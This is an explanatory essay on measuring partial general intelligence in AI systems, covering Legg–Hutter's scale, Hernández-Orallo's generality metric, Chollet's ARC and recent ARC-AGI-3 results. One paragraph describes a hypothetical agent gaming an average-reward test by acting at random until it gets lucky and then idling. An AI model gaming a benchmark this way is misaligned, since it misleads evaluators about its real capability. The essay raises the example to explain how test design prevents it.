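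Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent on up to 100,000 turns per environment. The random agent scored lowest, followed by one that only tracks the average reward for each action. Next were three versions of Q-learning, a standard method in which a program keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action will lead to in each situation. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, scored highest. Legg and Veness had expected this order. They also found that giving MC-AIXI more time to plan consistently raised its score.

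This is encouraging for measuring very weak systems, because all of these agents would get zero on a school exam. But MC-AIXI learned slowly, so it lost its lead when the episodes were shorter. A tester who stopped early would have ranked the most powerful agent too low. The expected order is also slightly weak evidence, since MC-AIXI approximates the agent that by definition scores highest.

The problem of tiny environments seems less severe in this test than Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's estimate suggests. Of the 200,000 usable programs that Legg and Veness generated, almost 40% had ten symbols or fewer, but a significant share had 20 or more. By 30 symbols, many environments looked incomprehensible to them. One reason is that Legg and Veness threw out programs that never read the agent's actions or never produced any output, which removed many of the simplest environments.

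Hernández-Orallo and Dowe instead designed an "anytime" test that adapts to whoever is taking it. The tester knows nothing about the examinee in advance, so the test begins with the simplest environments and allows very little time in each, perhaps a millionth of a second. The time then increases until the examinee can respond. The next environment is more complex if the examinee does well and simpler if it does badly. No environment appears twice, so memorising old ones doesn't help. The tester can stop at any time and get a rough score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs.

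In principle this avoids the floor effect, because a fly and a physicist would both end up with environments at about the right level. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also exclude environments where the agent's actions can't affect its reward, and require that random actions earn zero reward on average.

If the score were the average reward per action, an agent could game the test by acting at random until it got lucky, then doing nothing for the rest of the time to protect its average. It would get a positive score without learning anything. To prevent this, the test counts fewer of the agent's actions the longer it has been idle, dropping the most recent ones first, so an agent that stops after a lucky reward gradually loses credit for it.

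Franz (2015), in *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning*, proposes a measure specifically for partial progress. He complains that AI researchers have had no way to tell whether they are 10% or 50% of the way to general intelligence. Like Hutter, he thinks understanding the world is largely a matter of compressing data, which means finding short programs that reproduce it. His measure is the highest level of complexity up to which a system can compress all data.

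To apply it, a tester runs every program up to some length L, with a limit on running time, and records what each one prints. The system being tested sees only the printed strings and has to find short programs for them. If a string is 100 bits long, the best program is 20 bits, and the system finds one of 40 bits, its score for that string is:

(100 − 40) / (100 − 20) = 0.75

The tester averages these scores over all the strings and increases L once the average is close to 1. Franz compares this to filling a cup from the bottom. He wants a system that solves all the simple problems first, whereas most AI programs solve a few complicated problems and fail at many simple ones.

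Franz argues that this answers Dreyfus's complaint about climbing a tree to reach the moon, because a system that solves every problem up to a certain level is already general. But a system could do that without being general. There are only 2,047 programs of up to 10 bits, and a system could store all their outputs in a table. It would get a perfect score at L = 10 but have no answers to the problems added at L = 11. A system that tried every possible program would be general, but at 40 bits it would have about 2 trillion programs to try. Like Dreyfus's climber, both systems would make early progress by a method that can't take them much further. Franz knows that the number of programs grows exponentially, and says that the test is only meant to set researchers on the right track, using methods that don't rely on trying every program.

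He also mentions a more basic limit. A short program for calculating π produces the digits 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, but someone who had never heard of π probably couldn't work this out from the digits alone. A person who recognises them is using knowledge from elsewhere, and a test that assumes no prior knowledge can't give credit for that.

### Twenty people against a simple program

Legg and Hutter admitted that they didn't know how people would score on their scale. Our brains are specialised for information from human senses, and Legg and Hutter wondered whether some machine-learning programs might have more universal intelligence than we do.

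In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) tried to test whether one scale can measure any degree of intelligence. They gave a simplified version of Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's test, which did not adapt to the examinee, to 20 people from a university department, aged 20 to 50, and to a basic Q-learning program. Each environment was a small network of three to nine cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved around it in a repeating pattern. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited, and Evil left negative ones. The examinee had to work out which character was which, and then get to the right cells at the right time. A full test had seven environments and 350 moves.

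The researchers tried not to favour the people or the program. They showed the people coloured squares and neutral symbols, because a skull and crossbones for Evil would have given them information that the program didn't have.

The people averaged 0.237 and the program 0.259 on a scale where random moves earn about zero and the maximum is 1. The difference was not statistically significant. Both scored lower in more complex environments, as they should if the test measures something real. The correlation between complexity and score was stronger for the program (−0.44) than for the people (−0.26).

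Taken literally, this would mean that a program that fills in a table of numbers is about as intelligent as a university lecturer. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues don't believe this, and it isn't credible, because the program can't read a sentence or make coffee. They conclude that the test is probably not general enough, though they say the experiment can't establish this for certain.

The researchers helped the program by choosing its two settings from 400 combinations, each tried for 1,000 sessions in environments of this kind. Twenty people are also too few to rule out a modest difference in either direction. But the gap between a person and a table of numbers should be enormous, and it's hard to see how better settings could completely eliminate it from the results.

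The environments seem to be a bigger problem. Legg and Veness suspect that they contained simple random patterns, which programs handle well compared with humans. People are good at using what they already know, learning from others and building on earlier lessons, but none of this helps someone follow a symbol around nine cells. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues doubt that harder environments of the same kind would fix this, because the people tested already found some of the patterns very difficult and Q-learning gets better with more moves. They recommend environments that involve social skills and gradually accumulating knowledge.

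Low scores can therefore mislead as well as high ones. Algorithmic IQ ranks simple programs in a sensible order, but a similar test can still fail to separate those programs from people. If a new system scored 0.25 on the cells test, an observer couldn't tell whether it was more like Q-learning or a person.

### The choice of reference machine

The complexity of an environment depends on the programming language used to describe it. In a language designed for handling lists, an environment that involves lists needs a shorter program and so has a greater weight.

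Legg and Hutter point out that any general-purpose language can imitate any other using a translation program, so changing the language can't add more than the translator's length to any environment's complexity. A short translator adds relatively little to the complexity of an environment that takes a million bits to describe. But even a 10-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, which can completely change the weighting of the simplest environments.

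In the example with three environments, a different language might need 10 bits for the environment that used to need 2, and 2 bits for the one that used to need 10. The specialist's score would then drop from 0.25 to 0.001 while the broad agent's stayed at 0.14, so their ranking would reverse even though neither agent had changed.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), which Hutter wrote with Jan Leike, shows that an unfortunate choice of language can give AIXI a score as close as you like to the lowest possible intelligence. And for any fixed way of behaving that a program can carry out, even pressing the same button forever, some language gives a score as close as you like to the highest. Roughly speaking, the button-presser scores well in a language whose shortest programs describe environments that reward pressing that button.

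*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) therefore includes the weights explicitly in its definition of intelligence. An agent that is optimal for a given set of weights then has the highest possible intelligence under those weights, more or less by definition. Legg and Hutter's scale is objective only after someone has chosen a language, and the mathematics doesn't determine which one.

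The usual reply is that nobody would choose such a perverse language. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple, natural languages would make little difference to highly intelligent agents, and that it wouldn't affect their ranking of simple agents much either. Legg and Veness add some evidence for this, since BF was the first and only language they tried and it gave a sensible ranking. The ranking stayed much the same when they changed the number of symbols on the tape or swapped the positions of the reward and the observation. They describe this as one data point, and it predates Leike and Hutter's result by four years. But that result shows only that terrible choices exist, so an ordinary choice can still be fine, as the experiment suggests.

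Legg and Veness also mention Legg and Hutter's earlier suggestion that agents could train on sample environments before the test. A very powerful agent could then adapt to whatever language the testers had chosen. Weaker agents would adapt less well, so their scores would still depend on the language chosen.

The reference machine could also be a complicated one that resembles the real world, with three-dimensional space and some basic physics. The common environments would then be those an agent is likely to meet in reality. Legg and Veness consider this the best choice among complex machines, but much harder to build than the one they used. It would also abandon part of the original aim, because the scale would measure intelligence in a world like ours instead of intelligence in general.

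Bill Hibbard, another AI researcher, suggested leaving out all environments below a certain complexity, where the choice of language matters most. But Hernández-Orallo and Dowe note that a tester needs these environments to assess a system of low intelligence. This is a problem for measuring partial general intelligence, because a very weak system can earn rewards only in very simple environments, whose weights are the most arbitrary part of the scale.

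### How a system can be weak but general

Another weakness of the examples so far is that they combine capability and generality into one number. A score of 0.14 could come from an agent that does slightly well on every task or from one that does very well on a few. Hernández-Orallo later separated capability from generality by comparing a system's results on tasks of different difficulty.

This requires a measure of difficulty, and complexity isn't quite the right one. Legg and Hutter themselves describe an environment with very complicated rules that always gives the maximum reward. It takes many bits to describe, but an agent can do perfectly well by doing nothing. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) defines difficulty as the logarithm of the number of computing steps needed to find a good enough solution, including the steps needed to try out candidates and check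 them. With logarithms to base 2, a task that takes about 1,000 steps to solve has a difficulty of 10, and one that takes about a million has a difficulty of 20.

In 2021 Hernández-Orallo and four colleagues published a way to calculate both quantities, in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. They plot a system's rate of success, ψ, against the difficulty of the tasks, h. Capability is the area under this curve:

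C = ∫ ψ(h) dh

Generality depends on how sharply the curve falls. A perfectly general system succeeds at every task up to some difficulty and fails at everything beyond it. A specialist succeeds at a few very hard tasks and fails at many easy ones, so its curve is low and long. The spread of the curve is:

S = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − C²)

Generality is 1/S, so a smaller spread means a more general system. These three invented systems have the same capability:

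| System | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every task up to difficulty 3 | 3 | 0 | Unlimited |
| Solves half of the tasks up to difficulty 6 | 3 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Solves a tenth of the tasks up to difficulty 30 | 3 | 9 | 0.11 |

A single score would make these systems look identical, but the last one is a typical narrow program and the first is a bit like the small mammal that Adaptive AI was aiming for. A system that solved every task up to difficulty 1 would be weaker than all of them but still perfectly general. The calculation needs results from only one system, whereas the common factor psychologists extract from test scores requires results from a whole population.

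In 2010, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe doubted that an agent that solves every problem below 20 bits of complexity and none above it is more intelligent than one that does reasonably well across the whole range. Scoring generality and capability separately leaves less to dispute. If bits are a fair guide to difficulty, the agent that stops at 20 bits is more general, and the other may well be more capable.

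However, the generality figure can mislead when a system is extremely weak. A rock solves nothing at any difficulty, so its spread is zero and its generality is infinite. More realistically, a system that solves half of the tasks up to difficulty 0.6 has a generality of 3.3, ten times that of the system in the second row, because its curve has little room to spread. Comparisons of generality therefore make most sense between systems of similar capability.

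The result also depends on which tasks the tester includes. If all the easy tasks are about arithmetic, a pocket calculator will look very general. The measure shows how evenly a system performs across the tasks in the test, so someone still has to make sure those tasks are varied enough.

### Tests for animals and infants

Comparative psychologists, who study the minds of different species, already have many easy and varied tasks. One is to judge which of two quantities is smaller or larger. Hernández-Orallo describes how testers showed a dolphin called Talon two boards with different numbers of dots and rewarded him for choosing the one with fewer. Researchers have given versions of this task to pigeons, salamanders, hyenas, elephants and human children, among others.

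No single task of this kind is enough to detect general intelligence. Hernández-Orallo points out that a programmer can fairly easily write a program that recognises the dots, counts them and gets every answer right. A tester needs many such tasks, preferably ones that the programmer hasn't seen.

Animal-AI, which researchers at Imperial College London and the University of Cambridge introduced in 2019, puts a large collection of these tasks in one place. It is a simulated arena in which an agent moves around looking for "food", in the form of coloured balls, and avoids areas that end the attempt. The arena can contain walls, ramps, tunnels, transparent barriers and boxes that the agent can push. The full set has 900 tasks in ten families:

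- finding food
- choosing between different amounts of food
- getting around obstacles
- avoiding dangerous areas
- reasoning about space
- coping with changes in appearance
- navigating when the lights go out
- remembering objects that have gone out of sight
- comparing and adding up quantities
- using cause and effect, for example to reach food with a tool

The families range from things most animals can do to things only a few can, so a weak system can score well above zero. The organisers held a competition in 2019 and kept the test tasks secret, though developers could train their agents in the same arena with the same kinds of objects.

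In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022), Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues compared the results with those of 52 children aged 6 to 10. The children did significantly better than a sample of 30 agents on most of the tests, and better than the two highest-scoring agents in the competition. The children and the agents did about equally well on basic navigation, but the agents fell behind when they had to take a detour, work out by elimination where the food was, or remember that a hidden object still exists. Both groups did badly on tests that required using tools.

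This result is much more believable than the tie between Q-learning and the university staff, and it helps show what the agents lacked. An agent that finds visible food but forgets it as soon as it rolls behind a wall has learned to move towards coloured balls, and may lack any concept of objects in the arena.

Language models can take the tests too. In 2024 Matteo Mecattaf and colleagues, in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, gave models pictures of the arena and let them reply with simple commands for moving and turning. Without special training for the arena, the models could complete some of the tasks, but children did better. Those models are now about two years old, so the comparison doesn't show how current ones would do. The scores may also have understated the models' abilities at the time, since a model that can work out where the food is can still misjudge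 how many degrees to turn. Hu and Frank found a similar problem with awkward question formats in small language models.

Later work has continued to use agents trained in the arena. In 2025 Voudouris and colleagues published a new version of Animal-AI with buttons to press and dispensers that release food. They reported results for Dreamer-v3, a program that learns to predict what will happen next and uses those predictions to practise. This adds a stronger type of trained agent to the comparison, but its good scores are harder to interpret, because an agent that has practised in the arena for millions of turns may do badly anywhere else.

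Tests for infants avoid some of these problems because the infant only has to look. Psychologists show a baby a possible event and an impossible one, such as a toy that vanishes behind a screen, and measure how long the baby looks at each. A longer look at the impossible event suggests that the baby expected something else. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, a 2025 paper by Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta, applied this idea to models that predict missing parts of videos. The researchers compared how wrong a model's predictions were for possible and impossible events.

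Models that predicted an abstract summary of the missing part of a video usually made larger errors on impossible events, including ones in which objects vanished or changed shape, than on possible ones. Models that tried to predict every pixel, and language models that could process video, did not do much better than chance. One of the successful models beat chance after training on only about a week of unique video. Nobody had trained these models to spot impossible events, so they probably did not succeed through a routine built for the test. They have a small part of what an infant knows about objects, but they cannot move around to look behind a screen as an infant can.

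## The view that general intelligence is efficiency in learning new skills

Long practice makes good scores in Animal-AI hard to interpret, and François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, thought that every test of skill had this problem. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), he argues that developers can give a system as much skill at a task as they like by building in knowledge or adding training data. In his view, a system's intelligence is how efficiently it learns new skills.

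### Why skill isn't enough

When a person plays chess well, we can safely assume they are intelligent. Nobody is born knowing chess, so the player must have learned it, using abilities that would also have worked for learning many other things. This reasoning fails for the chess program Deep Blue, because its programmers did most of the learning. Chollet thinks people who credit a chess program with intelligence are confusing the program with the process that produced it. He concludes that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task itself consists of learning a broad range of new tasks.

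Chollet also rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to rank all possible agents on one absolute scale. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb mountains, but could not survive on Venus. Human minds have similar limits. People are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest route. Chollet therefore treats general intelligence as a matter of degree within a chosen range of tasks, and he chooses the range that matters to humans.

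### Chollet's measure

In simplified form, the measure for a single task is:

Intelligence = (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

The full version averages this over all the tasks in the chosen range.

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Skill | How well the system does the task after learning it |
| Generalisation difficulty | How much of the solution the system can't get just by fitting its practice examples, from 0 to 1 |
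| Priors | The relevant information the system had before it started |
| Experience | The new relevant information it gained from practice |

Suppose three systems learn an unfamiliar card game, and each reaches a win rate of 80%. The generalisation difficulty is 0.5. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can measure information in practice matches and assume that every match provides the same amount.

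| System | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 20 | 20 | 0.4 / 40 = 0.010 |
| Slow learner | 20 | 380 | 0.4 / 400 = 0.001 |
| System whose programmer wrote most of its strategy | 400 | 0 | 0.4 / 400 = 0.001 |

The three players would score the same on an ordinary test, but on Chollet's measure the fast learner scores ten times higher than the other two. If the test had only repeated the practice matches, the generalisation difficulty would be zero, and all three would score zero on Chollet's measure.

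A system with one per cent of a person's score might need 100 times as much information to reach the same skill, or it might learn from the same amount of information but reach only a hundredth of the skill. These seem like quite different kinds of partial general intelligence, and the single score doesn't distinguish them.

A bigger problem is that nobody can calculate the number for a real system. Like Legg and Hutter's formula, the full version relies on Kolmogorov complexity, and nobody knows how many relevant bits a language model has absorbed from its training text. So Chollet designed a test that tries to hold the bottom half of the formula roughly constant. Its puzzles rely only on knowledge that he thinks humans are born with or acquire very early, which psychologists call core knowledge. This knowledge includes basic geometry and the ideas that objects persist and hold together,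 that some objects pursue goals, and that small numbers of things can be counted and compared. The puzzles don't use words, arrows, cats or anything else people have to learn about.

Chollet wrote that systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes should not take it, because the comparison with humans would be unfair. Later users of the test have mostly ignored this condition. Language models plainly break it, because they are trained on a large part of the internet. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a technical report from the test's current organisers, argues that no prior knowledge or previously learned rules of thumb help with the original puzzles, but the test's later history makes this hard to believe.

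### From coloured grids to unfamiliar games

Chollet called his test the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle has a handful of examples showing a grid of coloured squares before and after some change. In the first example, a large blue shape might stay while a small red one disappears, so a solver could guess that the rule is "keep blue". If, in the second example, a large green shape stays and a small blue one disappears, the rule must be "keep the largest shape". The solver then has to apply the rule to a new grid. Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that now runs the tests, says in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* that the solver learns a mini skill from each puzzle and then has to demonstrate it.

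| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Task | Find the rule behind a few pairs of grids | The same, but with several steps or interacting rules | Play an unfamiliar game without instructions |
| Typical time for a person | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | A few minutes for most games |
| What counts | Correct grids | Correct grids | Levels completed, and how few actions they took |

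ARC Prize says that humans can solve all the tasks in the second and third versions of ARC-AGI, but this doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. The foundation tested 400 people on ARC-AGI-2, and Kamradt says they averaged 66%. The combined answers of five to ten people would include a correct one for every question.

ARC-AGI-3 contains 135 games, each with several levels. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move and sometimes click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player should have learned from earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level.

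The third version also measures efficiency directly. For each level that a system completes, it gets:

Level score = (human actions / system's actions)²

If the typical successful person needs 10 actions and the system needs 20, the system scores 25%. If it needs 50, it scores 4%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last five fifteenths. A system gets a small bonus for beating the human figure, and the testers stop it once it has used five times the human median number of actions.

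This arithmetic is very hard on weak systems. Imagine one that completes the first level of every game but needs three times as many actions as a person. It has worked out, without instructions, how to do something in 135 different games. Its overall score would be:

1/9 × 1/15 ≈ 0.7%

A system would score 20% if it completed the first two levels of every game as efficiently as a person. ARC-AGI-3 therefore has a floor effect, with a wide range of beginners all scoring in the bottom one per cent of the scale.

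### The scores from 2020 to 2026

The first programs to make progress on ARC were not very intelligent. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations, and similar programs dominated for the next three years.

Language models did even worse. GPT-3 scored zero in 2020, and GPT-4o got about 5% in 2024. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, this is because models trained only to predict text can retrieve and blend patterns from their training data but can't handle a new task, even an elementary one. That may be right, but language models improved enormously at almost everything else in those four years, and a test too hard to register a small ability to learn would have produced the same scores.

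Then OpenAI trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced a "breakthrough" by one of these models, o3. It scored about 76% on ARC-AGI-1, and about 88% with far more computing power. The foundation claims in its report that no other benchmark at the time had precisely identified the arrival of this ability. The foundation is not a neutral judge of its own test, but reasoning models did go on to be very useful, especially for programming, so the jump in scores wasn't misleading about their usefulness.

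ARC-AGI-2 remained difficult for a little longer. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 competition scored 24%, at a computing cost of $0.20 per task. By the time ARC-AGI-3 came out, the news site The Decoder described both earlier versions as effectively saturated.

Scores on the third version then rose much faster. These are the results on its semi-private games, which the foundation keeps hidden but has to send to the companies' servers during testing:

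| Model | Company | When | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | After the launch | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | After the launch | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | By July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | July 2026 | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | 62.7% |

The best score rose about 125-fold in six months, but that doesn't mean the models became 125 times better at learning. Because of the square in the formula, a system that halves its number of actions on a level gets four times the score. A system that gets past the easy first levels also starts to earn much larger shares of the total. Differences between scores below one per cent mean even less. Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% and its predecessor 0.50%, which is too small a difference to show that Opus 4.7 had less general intelligence.

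### What scores below one per cent concealed

A game, unlike a grid puzzle, leaves a record of everything the player tried. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays of the two models on the public games and the reasoning the models wrote down. AI coding agents compared each replay with a correct strategy for the game, and a person checked the findings.

The most common pattern was that a model noticed what an action did but failed to use it. In one game, the player has to rotate a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a target picture. By its fourth step, Opus 4.7 knew that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth, it had seen that another poured or dipped the paint. It never connected the two facts, and scored zero. Random key presses would probably also have scored zero, so the score doesn't reflect what Opus had worked out about the game.

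The models also confused the games with ones in their training data, such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 mistook one game about combining keys for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and used its actions to test that theory.

Two games that Opus 4.7 played show how badly a score can misrepresent what a model has understood. In the first, it completed the opening level in 37 actions while wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character. The mistake didn't matter on that level, but Opus kept the same theory on the next one, where the player has to match shapes and push them, and got stuck. In the second game, it correctly noticed within four steps that things moved in mirror image, and it completed the first level. It discovered only at step 227 that the line of reflection could move, and then it began inventing rules about punching holes. It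 scored 2.04% on the game it had misunderstood and 0.15% on the game it had partly understood.

ARC Prize also found that the two models failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 was quicker to find out how things worked, but it often settled on a wrong theory and acted on it with confidence. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, including some correct ones, but had trouble settling on any of them. In the mirror game, it identified the reflection effect but then kept considering whether the game was Tetris or Tower of Hanoi. A developer would need to fix different things in each model, which the scores of 0.18% and 0.43% don't show.

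This is some of the best evidence that a system can have part of an ability and still score almost nothing on a test of it. However, GPT-5.5 doesn't reveal its reasoning in the standard test, so the researchers ran it in a special mode that prompted it to explain itself more, and it may have played differently in that mode. Another possible reason for a model to keep reconsidering what game it was playing is that the testing software was deleting its reasoning.

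### One model, two scores

A language model has no memory of its own between turns. The harness, the software that manages the model's memory, tools and context during a test, has to send it all the information it needs. ARC Prize used a deliberately simple harness for all models. After each action, the harness gave the model its past moves and brief replies, but not the private reasoning behind them. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part.

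In July 2026, OpenAI complained about this in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026). The company had examined GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts and found that the model was working out each game afresh at every move. OpenAI then kept the model's private reasoning and, instead of deleting old material, used compaction, which replaces a conversation that has grown too long with a summary. On the 25 public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the same games.

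When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, the foundation tested it with two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best result of 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning and compacts long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
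|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning effort. The adapter runs also cost less because the model didn't have to repeat earlier reasoning.

The news site TNW notes in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and admits that it had done so too. The two figures come from different harnesses. With the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a huge improvement.

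Which of the two Astra scores is more useful depends on the purpose. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because it treats them all alike. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to cope with it. Astra coped partly by inventing a compressed, algebra-like notation for the positions of objects and the next few moves. The Standard harness measures this skill along with the ability to learn the game.

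But the adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people. The human testers could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. If they'd had to rely on their own brief notes instead, many would presumably have done much worse, and nobody would have taken this as a sign of low intelligence.

So the test does not measure only the model. A model with no record of earlier turns could hardly play these games, so every score depends on how someone chose to handle memory. This matters most for weak systems. GPT-5.5's score of 0.43% could reflect poor learning, poor note-taking, or both.

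Some harnesses provide much more than memory. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried them on the rest. With a harness built at Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game, up from 0.0% without it. On another game, the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The harness apparently contained a strategy that suited some games and not others, and that strategy would count as a prior in Chollet's formula. The adapter differs because it stores only what the model itself has worked out.

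Reports differ on how special the adapter is. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* calls it proprietary and says rival developers can't use it, whereas TNW says it relies on documented features that any developer can call. Both could be true, since any developer can use the features, but only with OpenAI's models.

Other companies have since reported similar jumps. Strands Agents, which makes open-source harness software, claims 99.95% for Opus 5, compared with the official 30.16%. The software company Agno gave a small model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, notes that GPT-5.6 had made, and its score rose from 37% to 96%. Both companies sell or promote the kind of software they were testing, so their figures need independent checks. But Agno's experiment illustrates Chollet's original argument, because the small model gained the skill from another model's experience without becoming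 better at learning.

### Other ways to get a high score

Critics have objected that the puzzles' format is unfair to language models. People see coloured shapes, while a model usually receives a long block of text representing the grid's cells. The foundation replies that Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game in this same format once it had the right strategy, so it must have been able to read the grid. This is a reasonable answer for that game, though the harness may have helped the model read the grid. Astra's results are more convincing, but they don't show that the format was harmless for weaker models, and Hu and Frank's experiments with small language models suggest that it probably wasn't.

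A program can also do well without much intelligence by searching heavily, as the 2020 competition showed. ARC-AGI-3 discourages this by counting actions. The designers also ran programs that pressed keys at random for up to a million steps, and aimed for levels that random play would solve no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

However, the score counts only actions in the game. A model can think for any length of time between moves, and even search through imaginary moves, without lowering its score. When ARC Prize gave Astra a harness that allowed it to run its own code, it wrote one program to solve mazes, another to handle combat and a third to predict where the patrols would go. Building an accurate simulation of an unfamiliar game takes considerable intelligence, so this is a legitimate approach. But because thinking isn't counted, the test can't distinguish a model that thinks quickly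 from a slower one running on a very large computer.

With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The foundation had expected machines to need many more actions than people even when they succeeded. Apparently, once a model has worked out a game, it plays about as efficiently as a person.

By other measures, Astra is much less efficient. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while the human testers received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. The action count also leaves out all earlier training, including the text Astra was trained on and any games it might have practised on, whereas Chollet's formula divides by both priors and experience. A model can therefore match a person's learning efficiency on ARC-AGI-3 while being far less efficient by Chollet's measure.

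The most serious objection is probably that models are trained on similar puzzles, and the foundation largely accepts this for the first two versions. While checking Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the testers noticed that its reasoning referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. These are the standard colours in ARC, but the prompt hadn't mentioned ARC or any colours. *ARC-AGI-3* cites this as strong evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC data.

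A developer could go further and ask a model to invent new puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of repetitions, the training puzzles would cover the possibilities so densely that most of the hidden puzzles would resemble them. This requires only enough similar grids, not every possible grid as in the scheme Roitblat imagined. The foundation believes something like this happened to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not anyone intended it.

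Specialised training can give even a small model a high score on ARC-AGI-1. *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), from the technology company Cognizant, describes a model with 75 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It trained only on ARC data, for a few hours on a single chip, and solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. It couldn't hold a conversation or write a program. Its score is about the same as the one that made o3 famous, although o3 faced a different set of puzzles. On ARC-AGI-2, the small model scored only about 17%.

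A broad system that reasons and a narrow one trained for the test can thus get the same score, so a good score on ARC-AGI-1 is no longer much evidence of partial general intelligence unless one also knows how the system was trained. This doesn't prove that o3 got its score in the narrow way.

ARC-AGI-3's designers tried to make it harder to prepare a system specially for the test. Only 25 of the games are public, and the hidden ones are deliberately different and more difficult. The official leaderboard tries to exclude specially prepared systems. Still, a company could train a model on thousands of invented games of the same general kind, and the ARC Prize Foundation sees only the model's outputs. The foundation also keeps 55 further games for its 2026 competition and plans to announce the results on 4 December.

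### Why a high score isn't AGI

At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman suggested that people might one day look back on it as the model with which AGI was created. The foundation called Astra's results meaningful progress towards generalisation but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it had announced that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system was AGI. Like chess, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of real life lacks.

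Another of Kamradt's definitions is that AGI will have arrived when nobody can come up with problems that humans can solve and AI can't. This explains why the foundation keeps replacing its tests. Each version starts with tasks that current systems can almost never solve, so scores begin near zero and then climb. Rising scores can show that systems are learning to do something new, but they don't measure how close a system is to general intelligence. In December 2024 o3 scored about 75%, while the much better Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% on a later version in March 2026.

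## The view that progress is a profile of human faculties

ARC-AGI mostly tests one ability, working out an unfamiliar rule or game. A system could be very good at this and still remember nothing from yesterday. Some researchers therefore prefer to list the abilities that make up human intelligence and test each separately.

### Ten abilities worth ten points each

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, takes such a list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which arranges human mental abilities in a hierarchy. General intelligence is at the top, followed by broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing, and then dozens of narrow ones, such as remembering the gist of a story. The theory comes from over a century of statistical work on test scores, and nearly all the major IQ tests that clinicians give to one person at a time now follow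 it to some extent.

Hendrycks and his co-authors give each of the ten broad abilities 10 points and count a system that earns all 100 as AGI. They divide each set of 10 points among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction (finding the rule behind some examples), 2 for deduction, 2 for understanding what other people know and believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation. The adaptation point comes from tasks like a card-sorting test in which the examinee is told whether each choice was right but not how to sort the cards.

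| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
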